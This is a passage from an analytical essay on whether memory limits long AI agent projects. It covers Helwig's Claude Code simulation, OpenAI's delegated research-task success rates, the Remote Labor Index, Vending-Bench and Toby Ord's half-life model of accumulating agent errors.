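*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a research simulation that Helwig began developing with Claude Code in January 2026 and that had 633,000 lines of code by August. Early in the project, the agent proposed building a subsystem in three sessions in a row, although the subsystem already existed but was not in use. The documents describing its design were in the agent's context window each time, so a lack of information cannot explain the repeated proposals.

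Helwig then changed the project's rules to require the agent to consult an inventory before proposing anything new, and had the harness warn the agent not to rebuild an existing subsystem when a request seemed to call for a new one. The repeated proposals stopped, but Helwig cannot tell which change, if either, was responsible. An agent planning a new subsystem has no reason to read a design document explaining how an existing one works, but it can check an inventory to see whether the subsystem already exists.

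Before Helwig tightened the rules, a warning about outdated claims appeared on about four in five relevant requests, so often that readers learned to skip it. The harness collects possible decisions and dead ends from each session, and someone reviews them before they enter the permanent record. Only 59 of 154 decisions and 47 of 186 dead ends passed.

Working from notes, the agent in this project could also waste time rediscovering something it had already established, or rely on a record that was no longer true. Helwig's rules therefore rank the evidence, with the running program's behavior first, then facts the agent has established in the current session, then documents and memories, and finally the model's general knowledge. The agent should use facts from the current session without deriving them again, but check an old document against the code before relying on it.

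Memory software can break too. Between July and the end of August, Helwig's harness recorded 78,933 runs of the small programs that save and retrieve information, and 85 of those runs failed. On the first day, 20 runs failed because the software could not read certain characters in the transcripts. Without a record of such failures, an agent would start a session with less information than it should have, and the agent and its user might not notice.

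Helwig's project is the longest of these cases, with about 90 restarts or compactions in its last two months. It shows that a project can continue through hundreds of interruptions if the agent inherits notes. But a person set the direction, made the important decisions and approved the work throughout, so the files were never the project's only memory. Nobody compared the agent with human developers or with an agent that had no notes, and the people and agent who built the system also reported the results.

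### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers everyday work rather than a single project. It estimates how often agents need no human help to complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long the tasks would take a person.

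| Estimated human time | Completed unaided in March 2026 | Completed unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates improved quickly, although OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If researchers learn what agents do badly and stop delegating it, the success rate rises even with the same agents.

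The type of task mattered more than its length. From August to mid-October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. This could be because the coding tasks require more context. The code has to fit a company's own hardware and software, whose quirks its engineers know from experience. The signs of a failing training run are more widely known, and someone can list them for the agent.

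The 54-point difference may have other explanations. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, which is difficult even for engineers who know the system. An agent that monitors a training run may succeed because nothing goes wrong. The two kinds of task may also differ in length. Neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports what the agents inherited from earlier sessions, so the difference can't be attributed to memory. If OpenAI gave agents an experienced engineer's briefing before each serving task and the success rate hardly rose, missing context would be a poor explanation for the difference.

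In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of low-quality output, which they called "AI slop." These complaints don't show whether a lack of memory is to blame. Judgement depends partly on knowing what a team has tried, but an agent could read about every past experiment and still choose a bad one to run next. The researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's Codex had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

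People at OpenAI still supply context, but they have less time for each agent. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day supervising would have about 1.4 hours for each eight hours of agent time. As agent time per researcher grows, a colleague who can answer questions becomes a less practical substitute for good notes.

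### Work outside software

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The freelancers took an average of about 29 hours per project. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent in the original results succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

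Agents have improved a lot since then, so that percentage is out of date. The comparison is still useful because freelancers usually know little about the client's organisation beyond the brief, though these freelancers may have been able to ask questions. Many of the agents' failures were corrupted files, missing parts or amateurish work. A freelancer who had never met the client would have avoided these failures, and an agent would not have learned how to draw a convincing building from a log of earlier sessions.

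Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, is a better test of staying consistent over time. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than the agent's context window holds. The agent has tools for keeping notes. In the original 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the simulation, but some of its runs collapsed. Agents forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they had not, and then rarely recovered. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on a later version that simulates a full year. It started with $500 and ended with an average of about $8,000.

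Andon Labs found no clear relationship between when the collapses in the original version began and when the context window filled up and the agent started to lose its earlier history. The agents often failed because they misread a situation and then acted on the mistake, even when the information they needed was still in the context window.

### Do long projects fail because errors accumulate?

If mistakes like these are the main problem, better memory would help long projects only a little. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model of accumulated failures fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

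p = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord compares h to the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model fits a task made of many steps, all of which have to succeed, and it suggests that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

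The heat pump study takes sixty days of eight hours each, or 480 hours. If the agent has a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, the study is 12 half-lives long, and the chance of finishing it without a fatal error is 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000. The 40 hours is a round figure, since Kinniment and colleagues stress that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. The calculation doesn't involve forgetting, so an agent with a perfect memory would have the same chance if it made errors at the same rate.

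Checking changes the result much more. If the agent or someone else catches 90% of fatal errors in time, the half-life rises from 40 hours to 400, and the chance of success rises to 44%. The last column of the table adds a 1% chance of losing something essential at each of the 59 handovers.

| Fatal errors caught in time | Chance of success, no handover losses | Chance of success, 1% risk per handover |
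|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 44% | 24% |
| 99% | 92% | 51% |

An agent that doesn't catch its errors will almost certainly fail, however good its memory is. Once it catches nearly all of them, handovers become the greater risk. This fits the compiler project, where tests caught many errors and sessions could restart often. Tests can also catch some handover losses, so the last column is probably too pessimistic for well-tested software. The whole calculation is also too strict for a market study, because a board can still use a report that gets one region wrong.

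Later evidence suggests that Ord's curve falls too steeply. If the chance of failure stayed constant throughout a task, as his model assumes, doubling the task's length would square the success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. Ord's model therefore predicts about 21% for tasks twice as long, but the agents completed 35%. In March, the prediction would have been 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. However, researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may hand over long ones only when they look easy, which would raise the success rate on long tasks.

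METR's measurements point the same way. Under Ord's model, the 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but METR's were only a quarter to a sixth as long. One way to allow for this is to let the risk fall as a task goes on:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

Ord's model is the case where k is 1. A ratio of a quarter gives a k of about 0.82, and a ratio of a sixth gives about 0.63. With these values of k, the heat pump study's chance of success without error correction rises from 0.02% to between 0.5% and 4%, so the project is still very likely to fail.

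A falling risk does not necessarily mean that agents get safer as they work. Ord points out that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the agent fails many of the risky ones early, so the average risk among the rest is lower even if each task's risk is constant. A more basic objection is that the model measures risk per minute of human time, and Nguyen and Fithian found that human time barely predicts difficulty for AI on short tasks.

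People also do better on long tasks than the model predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. They may be better at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes. Ord warns that the data combine people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant risk of failure.

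None of this evidence directly tests the effect of restarts. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, so success on them depends little on what an agent remembers from last month. If filling the context window were the main cause of failure, success should drop sharply once tasks are too long for the window. Ord's smooth curve shows no such drop, but few of the tasks he analysed were long enough to reveal one.

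An agent can also make errors because it forgets, such as putting the rejected trade association figures back into the spreadsheet. Other errors would remain however much its memory improved. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI. A complete record of the earlier sessions would have included the same error.
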